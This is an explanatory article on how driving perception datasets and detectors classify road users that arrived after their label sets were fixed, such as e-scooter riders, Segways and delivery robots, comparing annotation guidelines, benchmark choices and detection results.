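# E-scooters, delivery robots and other road users that appear after driving perception systems ship

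## How can a road user arrive after a perception system ships?

A perception system for driving is the hardware and software that turns the output of a vehicle's cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of surrounding objects, with the position, speed and class of each. Developers choose the classes, such as "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", before they train the software. Driver-assistance functions in ordinary cars rely on such a system, as do automated cars, which drive themselves with or without a person inside.

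New kinds of road user can appear after developers have chosen the classes a perception system recognizes. From late 2017, companies put tens of thousands of rental e-scooters on US streets in little more than a year. Small delivery robots began to cross roads in regular service, and driverless vans and taxis joined the traffic in some cities. A developer who wrote a list of classes in 2015 had little reason to include any of them.

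### From pixels to a braking decision

When a car comes up behind a person riding a stand-up electric scooter along the edge of a road, the car's camera captures many images a second. (Here, "e-scooter rider" means the person and the scooter together, as one road user.) In each image, a detector, which is a neural network trained on example pictures, puts a box around the rider and attaches a class label with a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes across images into a single object with a position, a speed and a short history. Motion prediction uses that history to estimate where the object will be over the next few seconds, and the planner picks a path and a speed that keep clear of the predicted positions. In automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function that brakes when it predicts a collision, the planner only decides whether to brake and how hard.

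The detector assigns the class label, but the label matters later, because prediction commonly uses different assumptions for different classes. In *MicroVision*, a set of labelled street images from Gothenburg, Rasch and Pai (2026) point out that an e-scooter rider can look like a pedestrian from afar but travel at about the speed of a cyclist. At 20 km/h, the rider covers about 11 metres in two seconds, while somebody walking at 5 km/h covers less than 3. A tracker that measures speed well will correct part of the error caused by labelling the rider a pedestrian, though how much depends on the design. Explicit labels play a smaller part in some newer systems, which train one network to turn sensor data into a driving path, but these systems still learn from recordings made up to a certain date.

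### When developers fix the list

A detector learns its classes from images that people have labeled. Annotators go through thousands of images, draw a box around each object (or correct a box that software has proposed) and choose its label from a fixed list of classes, called the label set. The trained detector can output only these classes. Annotators follow written rules, called an annotation guideline, to decide which class an object belongs to and where its box ends.

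*MicroVision* is a useful example because it covers vulnerable road users (people on the road without a vehicle body to protect them) and micromobility vehicles (small, light, low-speed vehicles for personal travel, such as bicycles and e-scooters). Its five label classes are pedestrian, cyclist, e-scooter rider, stationary bicycle and stationary e-scooter. The guideline counts a rider waiting at a red light as an e-scooter rider, but a person pushing a scooter as two objects, a pedestrian and a vehicle. It counts tricycles as bicycles because Swedish vehicle classification does.

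Rasch and Pai left out mopeds and the large cargo cycles that couriers use because too few appeared in the recordings. This is a sensible choice, since a detector learns little from a handful of examples, and such a small class unbalances the rest. But it also means that road users who are rare in the year of recording tend to be left out of the label set, and the finished detector does not change if they later become common.

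Labelling difficulty does not seem to be the obstacle, because people apply the e-scooter rider class consistently once it is defined. When three annotators independently labelled the same 258 images, they agreed more on e-scooter riders than on any of the other four classes. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.94 for e-scooter riders and 0.81 for pedestrians.

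An object outside the label set still has to come out of the detector as something or as nothing. Many detectors contain a closed-set classifier, one that must share its whole probability among the classes it was trained on. A common formula, the softmax, starts from a raw score *z* for each class and computes

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

so that the results always add up to 1. Say the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, and an e-scooter rider gets raw scores of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0. The probabilities come out at 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. Nothing in that 0.60 separates "probably a pedestrian" from "none of these, with pedestrian the nearest". The detector may also treat the rider as background and output no box at all. Some label sets soften the problem with a fallback class, such as "other" or "misc", for objects that fit no named class. Some vehicles also carry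 class-agnostic detection, which finds that something occupies space or moves without saying what it is.

### Two clocks

The arrival of a new kind of road user depends more on how many are on the street than on when it was invented. An American company made a stand-up scooter with a petrol engine, the Autoped, from 1915 to 1922. The Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeler that the rider stands on, was unveiled in December 2001, and its inventor, Dean Kamen, said it would make cars obsolete. CNN (2020) reported that production would stop on 15 July 2020. According to Engadget, the makers sold about 140,000 in those nearly twenty years, so a label set without a Segway class lost very little. One-wheels, which are self-balancing single-wheeled boards and unicycles that people ride standing, came later, with a compact seatless unicycle in 2011 and the Onewheel board in 2014.

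Shared e-scooters spread much faster. Bird's *The 5 Key Innovations Taking E-Scooters to ½ Billion Rides in 2021* dates the rental company's first fleet, in Santa Monica, California, to September 2017. NACTO's *Shared Micromobility in the U.S.*, a count by an association of city transport officials, reports that more than 85,000 e-scooters were available to the public in about 100 US cities by the end of 2018, and that people took 38.5 million trips on them that year. In about fifteen months, rental companies had put out more than half as many scooters in the US alone as the Segway's makers sold in two decades. The following year's edition, NACTO's *Shared Micromobility in the US* (2020), reports 86 million trips in 2019.

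The 2018 figure is a good estimate but not an exact one. NACTO counted only fleets of more than 150 vehicles in the hundred largest cities, which leaves out smaller towns and privately owned scooters. It also warned that cities had found discrepancies between company reports and their own spot checks. The Los Angeles, San Diego and Austin regions accounted for 40% of the trips, so a developer who recorded training data elsewhere in 2018 could have driven for weeks and seen hardly any scooters.

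Sidewalk delivery robots, small unoccupied machines that carry goods mainly on sidewalks and crossings, grew more slowly. Starship Technologies, a company founded in Estonia, began delivering groceries in the English town of Milton Keynes in April 2018 and had completed 50,000 commercial deliveries worldwide a year later, according to Starship Technologies (2019). Its *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) gives the company's own count of more than 3,000 robots in eight countries and 10 million deliveries. Realtid's *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*, a Swedish article that draws on *The Economist*, gives a somewhat lower figure of 2,414 robots at the end of 2025. Four months of growth or a different way of counting could explain the gap. The company also reports 125,000 road crossings a day, about forty for each robot, which matters more to drivers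 than the size of the fleet.

Fleet size also overstates how many robots are out at a given time. Serve Robotics, an American operator, owns 2,000, but had 792 at work on an average day in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Serve Robotics expands DoorDash deal, adds Grubhub post-Uber Split*. Some of Serve's robots work in hospitals, as its chief executive said in NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, and those may never meet a car. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* gives an investment-bank analyst's estimate of roughly 5,000 delivery robots in the whole United States.

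Driverless vans share the road with cars. The Chinese manufacturer Neolix (2026) claims to have more than 25,000 of them in over 300 cities. No outside count confirms that total, but Xinhua's *Autonomous vehicles boost smart logistics in Shenzhen, China's Guangdong* (2026) reports 837 driverless delivery vehicles from all operators in Shenzhen alone in July 2026. There are probably fewer robotaxis, which are automated cars that carry paying passengers. Goldman Sachs estimated that there were about 7,000 worldwide in 2025, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem*.

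The data that perception systems learn from arrived more slowly. *Machine Learning in Micromobility* (Yan, Kaundanya and colleagues, 2025) surveys 19 datasets on bicycles, e-bikes and e-scooters. The longest-running ones go back to 2014, but they are mostly operators' trip records, which can show when a bike left its dock but can't be used to train a detector to recognize riders. Many of the shorter datasets that research teams collected for a particular purpose date from 2021 or later. *MicroVision* appeared eight and a half years after Bird's first fleet, and in it Rasch and Pai still criticized existing open datasets for grouping riders with pedestrians as "person" or omitting e-scooters.

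| Date | On the street | In public data |
|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | Dean Kamen unveils the Segway | |
| 2014 | The Onewheel board goes on sale | Long-running trip records begin (Yan and colleagues) |
| September 2017 | Bird starts its first shared fleet | |
| 2018 | 38.5 million US e-scooter trips (NACTO); robot grocery deliveries begin in Milton Keynes | |
| 2019 | 86 million US e-scooter trips (NACTO) | |
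| 2021 onwards | | Research teams start many short collection projects (Yan and colleagues) |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | | Rasch and Pai record *MicroVision* |
| March 2026 | | Rasch and Pai publish it |
| April 2026 | More than 3,000 delivery robots (Starship Technologies) | |
| July 2026 | More than 25,000 driverless vans (Neolix) | |

Public datasets are an imperfect guide to the perception software in any particular vehicle. Companies that build driving software label their own recordings, mostly in private, and some may have added an e-scooter class long before academics did.

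How much a late label matters depends on who controls the vehicle afterwards. A robotaxi operator owns its cars, brings them back to a depot and can update their software as often as it likes. If its engineers notice a new kind of vehicle in the recordings, they can label it, retrain the detector and install the new version in every car. Some makers of private cars update driver assistance remotely, but in many cars the emergency braking software changes only if a workshop updates it. A car built in 2016 may still be in daily use in 2026. If its maker never revised the braking software, its owner may meet e-scooters every morning with a detector trained before the scooters appeared in Santa Monica in 2017.

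### New in what respect?

A new road user can differ from older traffic in shape, behaviour or legal standing, and can differ in one of these without differing in the others. A delivery robot has a new shape. According to Realtid, Starship's is a six-wheeled box that weighs about 35 kilograms and moves at no more than 6 km/h. No ordinary road user looks much like it, so a detector may output no bounding box for it, or one with an arbitrary label.

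An e-scooter rider has a mostly familiar shape, that of an upright person, but behaves in unfamiliar ways. The detector may well find the rider, but the system then has trouble predicting what the rider will do. Driverless vans largely fit this description too, because they are recognisable as vans but have no driver to wave another driver through. The one in NDTV's *How China's Delivery Robots Are Learning To Tackle Night Shifts* is boxy, travels at 45 km/h and has a bank of sensors behind the glass where a driver would normally sit.

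A road user's legal status can change while its appearance stays the same. Bird's scooters had been in Santa Monica for about four months when Gupta (2018) wrote in a city notice, *Safety Tips for Using a Motorized Scooter*, that the company had no business licence to operate on public rights-of-way. Many states' motor vehicle codes did not define e-scooters, as NACTO noted, and by the beginning of 2019 legislators in 26 states had introduced more than 44 bills about them. The law affects whether riders use the sidewalk, the cycle lane or the roadway, so a prediction model that learned where they travel under one rule may be wrong after the rule changes.

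This problem stems from a puzzle about words that philosophers discussed long before anyone trained a detector. A concept has open texture when its rules of use leave some unforeseen cases undecided. For example, a library rule that lets each member borrow six "books" is clear until somebody asks whether an audiobook download counts. Rereading the rule does not help, because nobody was thinking of audiobook downloads when they wrote it.

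"Pedestrian" and "cyclist" may be concepts of this sort. If an e-scooter rider is an old kind of road user on an unusual vehicle, one of the existing classes was already correct, and the annotation guideline only needed a sentence to say which. If the rider is a new kind of road user, no label on the old list was correct, and more careful annotation would not have helped.

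## Where did driving datasets put people on scooters and one-wheels?

In 2019 the American robotaxi company Waymo released the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of recordings from its cars. The dataset's annotation guideline counts people "riding kick scooters (including electric kick scooters), segways, skateboards, etc." as pedestrians, and people riding bicycles as cyclists. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) reprints the rules for pedestrians, and *CorrMem* (2026) repeats the sentence about scooters word for word.

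Unlike Waymo, some dataset teams put scooter riders in a general "rider" class, some sent unusual vehicles to a fallback class, and some created a new class. Each of these choices, including Waymo's, leaves some distinctions out of the labels, so a detector trained on those labels cannot learn them.

### Pedestrians at 20 km/h

Under the Waymo guideline, annotators draw one box around both the rider and the scooter. If a pedestrian is pushing a bicycle, the pedestrian's box leaves out the bicycle.

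Putting scooter riders in the pedestrian class was deliberate, since the wording "including electric kick scooters" mentions them explicitly. There is a reasonable case for it, because a rider is as upright and unprotected as somebody on foot. The pedestrian class is also large, so a detector has plenty of examples to learn from, and software that keeps well clear of pedestrians will keep well clear of riders too.

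Merging scooter riders with pedestrians loses information about how they move. *nuScenes* (2020), which describes another public driving dataset recorded in the US and Singapore, gives average speeds of 1.3 metres per second for moving pedestrians and 4 for moving bicycles. An e-scooter rider at 20 km/h (5.6 metres per second) is faster than both. A prediction model trained on Waymo's pedestrian labels therefore gets a few very fast pedestrians among many slow ones, with no label to distinguish riders from people on foot.

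*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced Waymo's perception dataset, lists four kinds of object labeled with boxes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. *Perception*, a page on Waymo's website, describes finer labels, with 23 classes for individual laser-scanner points and 28 for regions of camera images. Both sets of finer labels separate people on bicycles from people on motorcycles, but neither has a class for scooter riders. Waymo's motion prediction dataset does have a type called "other", according to py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset*, the documentation of a software tool that converts driving datasets.

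Vats, Rathee and Davis found that Waymo's labels for image regions often did not follow the guideline, and sometimes followed it at one moment of a scene but not at another. For their own experiments they picked out 101 images that did comply. Some of the mismatches may not be mistakes. The guideline covers boxes, whereas the 28 image classes include "pedestrian object", so the people who outlined image regions may have followed a different rule for things that pedestrians carry. Sloppy outlines matter more for scooter riders than for most pedestrians, because the extra object inside the outline is the only sign in the label that the pedestrian is on wheels.

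Detectors trained on COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, also group scooter riders with people on foot. COCO has no rule about scooters, but it has a class "person" and none for stand-up scooters. *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (2021) ran a COCO-trained detector over recordings from a car, which classified e-scooter riders as persons. The detector supplied the boxes, but the team then had to enlarge them, crop out the people and separate the scooter riders from the other pedestrians by hand. Anyone who wants to recover e-scooter riders from an existing "person" or "pedestrian" class faces much the same work.

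A dataset can avoid some of this loss by adding attributes to a broad class. *CAR* (2021) adds them to the street images of Cityscapes, a well-known driving dataset. Each pedestrian gets a yes-or-no entry for using a vehicle, such as a bicycle, motorcycle, scooter or wheelchair. A developer can use the entry to filter out people on vehicles, but it does not record which kind of vehicle they are using.

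### Riders of wheelchairs, horses and open-top cars

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) has separate classes for person and rider, and later datasets have used the same split. *InfraParis* (2023), a dataset from the Paris region, defines a rider as a human who uses a device to travel some distance. The definition covers people on bicycles, motorbikes, scooters, skateboards, horses and rollerblades, as well as people in wheelchairs, road-cleaning cars and open-top cars.

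"Rider" is probably a better label than "pedestrian" for someone on an e-scooter, because most others in the class also move faster than people walk. But the class is so broad that the label alone predicts little. It can cover both a wheelchair user moving at walking pace on the sidewalk and the driver of an open-top car doing 50 km/h in the traffic lane. A system that has only this label must get nearly everything else from the tracker or from a separate label for the vehicle.

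The *InfraParis* rules also show how guidelines written with bicycles in mind can be hard to apply to scooters. Somebody who stands next to a bicycle with both legs on one side counts as a person. This test works for a bicycle, which has a frame to straddle, but a scooter has no such frame, so a rider who waits at a light with one foot on the deck and one on the ground is neither clearly astride it nor clearly beside it. Scooters without riders go into a class called "motorcycle and bicycle", along with motorbikes and mopeds, which suggests that the team may have been thinking mainly of sit-down motor scooters.

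Cycling advocates want cyclists to have their own object class. In December 2021, the self-driving startup Argo AI released guidelines for driving safely around cyclists, which it had developed with the League of American Bicyclists, according to The Star's *The AI that could help prevent accidents between self-driving cars and cyclists* (2021). The first of the six guidelines, which are printed in Telematics Wire's *Argo AI and The League of American Bicyclists establish autonomous vehicle guidelines*, is that developers should make cyclists a distinct object class because they behave differently from scooter users and pedestrians. The League's *Autonomous Vehicle-Cyclist Interaction Guidelines* (2023) repeats all six with the endorsement of Cruise, which was then offering paid rides in automated cars. Waymo has also endorsed the League's work, according to its *Advocacy meets innovation*.

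A developer who follows this guideline cannot use a combined class like the one in *InfraParis*. But the guideline doesn't specify which class scooter users should go in, and the cyclists' advocacy group behind it had no particular reason to settle that. Waymo's dataset already complies, because its cyclist class contains only cyclists and its pedestrian class includes scooter riders.

### Segways and trailers

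KITTI is among the oldest widely used driving datasets. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded it from a Volkswagen station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, on five days in September and October 2011. Their paper, *Vision meets Robotics*, defines eight classes. Seven are for ordinary road users such as cars, trams and cyclists. The eighth is a fallback class, "Misc", for which the paper gives two examples, trailers and Segways.

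This was a sensible decision in 2011, when Segways were rare. The label preserves the object's size, position and movement, but not the fact that a person is standing on it. A detector trained to recognize "Misc" would have to learn a single category that includes both Segway riders and trailers, which have little in common. "Misc" also gives the planner no information about whether the object might suddenly step off the kerb.

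*SemanticKITTI* (2019) labels KITTI's laser scans point by point and also has fallback labels. Its annotators hid points they had already labelled to avoid overwriting them. If a point was ambiguous or fitted no class, they could give it a fallback label and hide it too. A fallback class can therefore contain real objects of unlisted kinds mixed with points that nobody could identify, and a developer looking for unlisted vehicles has to sort through everything else in it.

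The laser scanner also limits what can be labelled. *SemanticKITTI* does not label riders separately from their bicycles and motorcycles, because a single scan has too few points to tell the two apart. A stand-up scooter has a thin stem and low deck, so it presumably returns even fewer points. The recordings are also from 2011, six years before Bird's first fleet, so relabelling them will not turn up streets full of rental scooters.

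### A class of their own

Several teams created a new class. *nuScenes* had one called "personal mobility", which naturally fits somebody on a scooter or a Segway. *Argoverse 2* (2023), the second dataset from the self-driving company Argo AI, has "wheeled rider" and "wheeled device" among its 30 classes. Rasch and Pai have classes for e-scooter riders and stationary e-scooters, and *SearchAD* (2026) has one for Segways. *LynxScenes* (2026), a dataset for wheel-legged robots, has "scooter" and "scooter rider". It also has "robot dog", in the same group as excavators, forklifts and ordinary dogs and cats.

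A new class keeps the information that the other choices discard, but it starts with few examples, and somebody has to define its boundaries in words that predate the new vehicles. The first *Argoverse* (2019) defined a bicycle as a two-wheeled vehicle without a motor that a person pedals, and a motorcycle as a two-wheeled vehicle with a motor whose rider straddles the engine. An e-scooter has two wheels and a motor, but no pedals and nothing to straddle, so it meets neither definition.

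Even a definition written for small personal vehicles can leave it unclear where an e-scooter rider belongs. An undated guideline from Scale AI, a company that labels data for other firms, has a "wheeled pedestrian" class that covers people on non-motorized scooters, skateboards, roller skates and Segways. It excludes bicycles, motor scooters and motorcycles. The word "non-motorized" seems to exclude e-scooter riders, but Segways have motors and are on the list, so the writer can't have meant to exclude every motor. The "motorcyclist" class covers people on motorcycles and quad bikes, so it doesn't fit an e-scooter rider well either. Two careful annotators following this guideline could put the same rider in different classes.

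*Mixed Signals* (2025), a dataset of laser scans from several vehicles and a roadside unit, defines its class "portable personal mobility vehicle" in two conflicting ways. The published definition covers electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways, and puts mopeds with the motorcycles. The instruction sheet for the annotators put mopeds in the portable class, next to Segways, and listed "scooters" under motorcycles. An annotator who followed the sheet literally would have labelled an e-scooter as a motorcycle, and a researcher relying on the published definition would then look for it in the wrong class. Much of the confusion comes from the word "scooter", which can mean a board that people stand on or a small motorcycle that they sit on.

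This problem is avoidable. Rasch and Pai's annotators had a definition that settled doubtful cases in advance, and they agreed more on e-scooter riders than on any other class.

The table sets the datasets side by side. A dash means that the published class list or definition does not settle the case.

| Dataset and year | Person riding a scooter | Person on a Segway or one-wheel | Parked scooter |
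|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, recorded 2011 (Geiger and colleagues) | – | Misc (Segways) | – |
| COCO, 2014 | person | person | no class |
| Waymo Open Dataset, 2019 (Vats and colleagues) | pedestrian | pedestrian | – |
| *SemanticKITTI*, 2019 | fallback class if no other fits | fallback class if no other fits | fallback class if no other fits |
| *nuScenes*, 2020 | personal mobility | personal mobility | – |
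| *InfraParis*, 2023 | rider | rider, by its general definition | motorcycle and bicycle |
| *Argoverse 2*, 2023 | wheeled rider | wheeled rider | wheeled device |
| *Mixed Signals*, 2025 | portable personal mobility vehicle (definition) or motorcycle (annotators' sheet) | portable personal mobility vehicle | same as with a rider |
| MicroVision, 2026 (Rasch and Pai) | e-scooter rider | – | stationary e-scooter |
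| *LynxScenes*, 2026 | scooter rider | – | scooter |

Driving datasets hardly ever mention one-wheels by name. Their riders fall into whichever class covers the most similar listed vehicle. Waymo's list includes them only through the "etc." after "skateboards". KITTI's annotators would most likely have labeled a one-wheel rider "Misc", as they did Segways, but no rule required it.

Parked scooters get even less attention, although rental scooters sit unused for most of the day and some end up lying in the road. A driving system can treat a parked scooter as a static obstacle without identifying it. A separate class helps mainly when somebody is about to step onto the scooter, because the obstacle then becomes a road user.

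### Labelled but not scored

*nuScenes* includes labels for personal mobility users, but its benchmark, the standard test for comparing detectors on the dataset, excludes them.

The annotators used 23 classes. For the detection benchmark, the *nuScenes* team merged similar classes and removed any with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten. Personal mobility became "void", the team's term for a class that the benchmark does not use, as did strollers, wheelchairs, animals, ambulances and police cars. *data card nuScenes*, a summary of the dataset, gives the number of boxes for each original class.

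| Class that annotators assigned | Boxes | Class in the detection benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | pedestrian |
| Police officer | 727 | pedestrian |
| Personal mobility | 395 | void |

Construction workers, children and police officers also have fewer than 10,000 boxes each, but they stayed in the benchmark because the team judged them similar enough to adults to merge. So rarity alone did not exclude personal mobility users. The team also judged them too different from pedestrians to merge, even though the full class name, "human.pedestrian.personal_mobility", puts them under pedestrians. Waymo's guideline groups them with pedestrians.

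The *nuScenes* annotators labelled two frames per second, so a rider in view for ten seconds accounts for about twenty boxes. All 395 boxes add up to little more than three minutes of one rider in view.

The small number of examples was a good statistical reason to leave the class out. The benchmark's main measure of detection is mean average precision, which scores each class by combining how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, then averages the classes with equal weight. As an eleventh class, personal mobility would have determined an eleventh of the total based on a few hundred boxes, so good or bad luck in a single encounter with a scooter could have changed the ranking of the detectors.

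Having enough boxes does not guarantee a good result either. Bicycles had enough to be included in the benchmark, but PointPillars, a detector that works from laser scans, reached an average precision of only 1.1% on them, against 59.7% on pedestrians. *nuScenes* suggests that many of the missed bicycles were parked and partly hidden away from the road, and reports that the figure for bicycles rose to about 30% when only objects on roads and sidewalks were counted. Researchers could notice and investigate the low score because the benchmark included bicycles, but they could not do the same for personal mobility users, which it left out.

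The exclusion also affects what researchers try to improve. A detector can miss every scooter rider in *nuScenes* without lowering its score. If it reports a rider as a pedestrian, its score may drop slightly, because the scoring software may find no pedestrian there to match the report and count a false alarm. For a driver, though, a detector that mislabels a scooter rider is much better than one that misses the rider.

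If personal mobility had been merged into pedestrians, its 395 boxes would have made up less than 0.2% of the pedestrian class. The detectors' scores would hardly have changed, and researchers would have learned nothing more about scooter riders. For that, they would have needed a separate result for personal mobility, reported next to the average but not included in it.

Other benchmarks have narrowed their labels in the same way. The first *Argoverse* had 15 classes and scored three of them. *Argoverse 2* scores 26 of its 30, so a benchmark can keep most of a large label set. *Mixed Signals* has labels for ten classes, but the models in its benchmark detect only vehicles, bikes and pedestrians. *InfraParis* has object detection boxes only for the class "person", so its broad rider class appears only in the labels for image regions.

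The *nuScenes* benchmark leaves personal mobility devices out of its scoring, while Waymo's guideline has annotators label scooter riders as pedestrians. The *nuScenes* problem is much easier to fix because the personal mobility labels are still in the published data. A researcher can restore the class by changing one entry in the list that maps annotators' classes to benchmark classes, although a detector trained on 395 boxes would not be very good. To identify scooter riders in the Waymo data, someone would have to recheck every labeled pedestrian.

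## How well do detectors tell an e-scooter rider from a pedestrian?

A detector trained with a separate class for e-scooter riders, and a few thousand examples of them, recognizes riders well when they are close and in full view. Rasch and Pai tested three detectors on their *MicroVision* images, and all three scored highest on this class. Detectors do much worse when riders are far away or partly hidden, or when the training data included only a few hundred examples.

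There is little research on the subject. *Towards Autonomous Riding* (2025), a review of perception and control for two-wheelers, found no more than ten papers on detecting riders and e-scooters in three years. Nearly all used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") or a similar detector. YOLO is a family of fast detectors that find and classify objects in a single pass over the image.

### Widening the box

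Kumar Apurv, Renran Tian and Rini Sherony published *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* in 2021, with support from a Toyota research centre. They started with YOLOv3, a detector trained on the COCO photographs. It classified scooter riders as persons, so they kept it and added a second step that checks whether each detected person is riding a scooter.

YOLOv3 first puts a box around every person in the image. A box that fits the person tightly cuts off most of the scooter, so the software enlarges it. If the original box has its top left corner at (x, y), a width of w and a height of h, the new box has

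corner (x − w, y), width 3w, height 1.25h

The software enlarges the box around each person by adding the box's full width on each side and a quarter of its height at the bottom, where the wheels are. A person 40 pixels wide and 120 tall gets a box of 120 by 150. The software cuts out this area, scales it to 160 by 160 pixels and passes it to MobileNetV2, a small image classifier. The classifier outputs a number between 0 (not riding) and 1 (riding).

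Researchers drove a car with six cameras and recorded 83 interactions with e-scooter riders. They trained a classifier to tell riders from other people, using about 19,000 cropped images, half of which showed riders. They then tested it on 2,497 crops from 12 interactions on a different day. The classifier correctly labeled 1,137 of the 1,269 crops of riders and 1,131 of the 1,228 crops of other people, an accuracy of 0.91.

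This test is easier than real driving, because every crop contains a person whom YOLOv3 has already found. The team therefore also ran the whole pipeline on 276 uncropped images from the same 12 interactions. It correctly identified 127 of the 171 riders in them, a recall of 0.74. It classified 13 of the others as pedestrians and missed the remaining 31.

Most of the failures came from YOLOv3 missing people, and few came from the classifier confusing riders with pedestrians. Among the people YOLOv3 found, the classifier was right about 127 of 140 riders and 616 of 622 pedestrians. Scooters don't seem to have caused the misses, since YOLOv3 missed 37% of the pedestrians but only 18% of the riders. Apurv and colleagues note that many of the missed riders were far away. The pipeline reduces each image from 2,048 pixels wide to 416, so a rider 100 pixels tall shrinks to about 20.

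These are good figures for a first attempt, but they come from just 12 encounters. The cameras took ten images a second, so the test set has roughly a hundred crops of riders per encounter, many of them nearly identical. The team also reports trouble with distant riders facing away from the camera, because their bodies hide the scooter. A driver approaching a scooter from behind has the same view.

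### Riders who are partly hidden

Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*, criticized the 2021 test data for including very few partly hidden riders. They built a harder test from 1,130 images, mostly from the web, with 543 riders and 587 pedestrians and cyclists. Between 0 and 99% of each person is hidden. Some obstructions were in the original photo, and the team pasted others over the rider.

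The 2021 method scored 0.439 on this test and the team's own method scored 0.599. Both look strangely low for a question with two possible answers. Tossing a coin would get about 0.5, and answering "not a rider" every time would get 0.52. The team calculated accuracy as

(TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of riders labelled as riders, TN the number of others labelled as others, and FP and FN are the two kinds of error. But the classifier only gives an answer about people whom the person detector has found. Anyone the detector misses apparently counts as an error, so the pipeline has to succeed twice. If the detector finds half the people and the classifier is right about nine in ten of those, the score is 0.45.

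The paper reports a 15.93% gain over the 2021 method, but this figure is the difference between the two accuracies in percentage points. The relative improvement is about 36%.

The new method uses a different person detector, CenterNet, and a different rule for enlarging the box. If a box is less than 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, something is probably hiding part of the person, so the software extends the box further down to where the scooter should be. A stronger classifier, ResNet101, then labels the crop. When Gilroy and colleagues changed only the classifier in the old pipeline, the score rose only to 0.460, so nearly all of the improvement came from finding more people and cropping the image better. They changed the detector and the box rule together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

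Accuracy generally fell as more of the rider was hidden, but the new method was more accurate than the old one at every level. The overall score of 0.599 depends on how many images the team chose for each level, and nobody could be expected to recognize a rider who is 95% hidden. The score is therefore not the chance that a car in a city will recognize a rider.

Telling a rider from a pedestrian also depends on which part of the rider is hidden. A parked car hides the scooter and the legs but leaves the head and shoulders visible, and these look the same on a rider as on a pedestrian. A single image may then contain nothing that distinguishes the two, however good the classifier is. The rider's speed would distinguish them, but measuring it takes several images. Gilroy and colleagues suggest comparing successive images for riders who are further away, but consider this too slow for a rider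 who suddenly comes out from behind a parked vehicle.

### Training on riders directly

Both of these pipelines start with a detector that has no class for scooters. For *MicroVision*, Rasch and Pai instead trained detectors directly on their five classes. The dataset has 34,866 labelled objects in 8,706 images, which they recorded in Gothenburg over a full year. The objects include 17,032 pedestrians and 5,091 e-scooter riders. That is about thirteen times as many riders as there are personal mobility users in *nuScenes*.

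The most important labelling decision was to treat the rider and the scooter as one object, so a detector learns what the two look like together and doesn't have to find a thin scooter underneath a person. According to Gilroy and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues instead detected riders and scooters as separate classes in 2021 and then paired them up, which let them notice when somebody was lying flat beside a scooter and might have fallen. Their reported accuracy of over 0.9 is weak evidence because they had only 200 images.

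*MicroVision* also has labelling rules for borderline cases. Two people on one scooter count as one e-scooter rider. A person stepping onto a scooter counts as riding it, but a person pushing one does not. A person's bounding box includes a backpack but not a wheeled suitcase. Annotators labelled scooters that had fallen over or lost a wheel. One-wheels and mopeds have no class.

Rasch and Pai trained three detectors of different designs and tested them on scenes they had kept out of the training data. The scores in the table are average precision, from 0 to 1, averaged over ten increasingly strict requirements for how closely the detector's box must match the annotator's. A box in slightly the wrong place therefore lowers the score even when its label is correct.

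| Detector | All five classes | E-scooter rider | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Stationary e-scooter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR | 0.726 | 0.889 | 0.813 | 0.629 | 0.702 |
| YOLO11 | 0.687 | 0.865 | 0.766 | 0.597 | 0.692 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.580 | 0.789 | 0.669 | 0.499 | 0.510 |

All three detectors scored higher on e-scooter riders than on any other class. Even Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015, reached 0.789, which suggests that older software could have detected riders reasonably well if it had been trained on labeled examples of them. Scores for pedestrians were lower partly because many of them were small figures in the background. Size doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because RF-DETR also did better on riders than on pedestrians when both were large in the image (0.950 against 0.869).

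These scores limit how often a detector could have called a rider a pedestrian, but they don't measure it directly, and Rasch and Pai give no full count of which classes the detectors confused. To reach an average precision of 0.889, a detector must place a correctly labelled box on roughly nine in ten riders. Some of those boxes may have low confidence, though, and the same rider may also get a second box with a different label.

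Most of the confusions the paper describes involve borderline cases that its annotation guideline had to address. YOLO11 correctly detected pedestrians pushing bicycles, but sometimes added a box for a cyclist who wasn't there. Both YOLO11 and RF-DETR sometimes included a pedestrian's suitcase in the pedestrian's box, and RF-DETR occasionally assigned that box the wrong class.

Stationary scooters were harder to identify than riders, for both people and software. Annotators' agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.73 for stationary scooters, the lowest of the five classes, compared with 0.94 for riders. Parked scooters often stand in dense clusters and block one another from view.

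Distance was a much bigger problem than the choice of label. For riders who were small in the image, RF-DETR's score fell to 0.499, while YOLO11 scored 0.574. "Small" here includes a rider 60 pixels wide and 150 tall in an image 1,920 pixels across. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so its software has to recognize riders while they are still small. This matters less for somebody on a scooter because, as Rasch and Pai point out, distant road users are usually a less immediate danger.

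The team carried the camera on foot or mounted it on the handlebars of a bicycle or scooter, rather than on a car, because the wider project aims to build a camera-based warning system for e-scooter and e-bike riders. Many of the images were therefore taken on sidewalks and cycle paths. Yan and colleagues warn that datasets made for automated cars work poorly for micromobility because the perspective and vibration differ. A detector trained on *MicroVision* may have similar trouble in a car.

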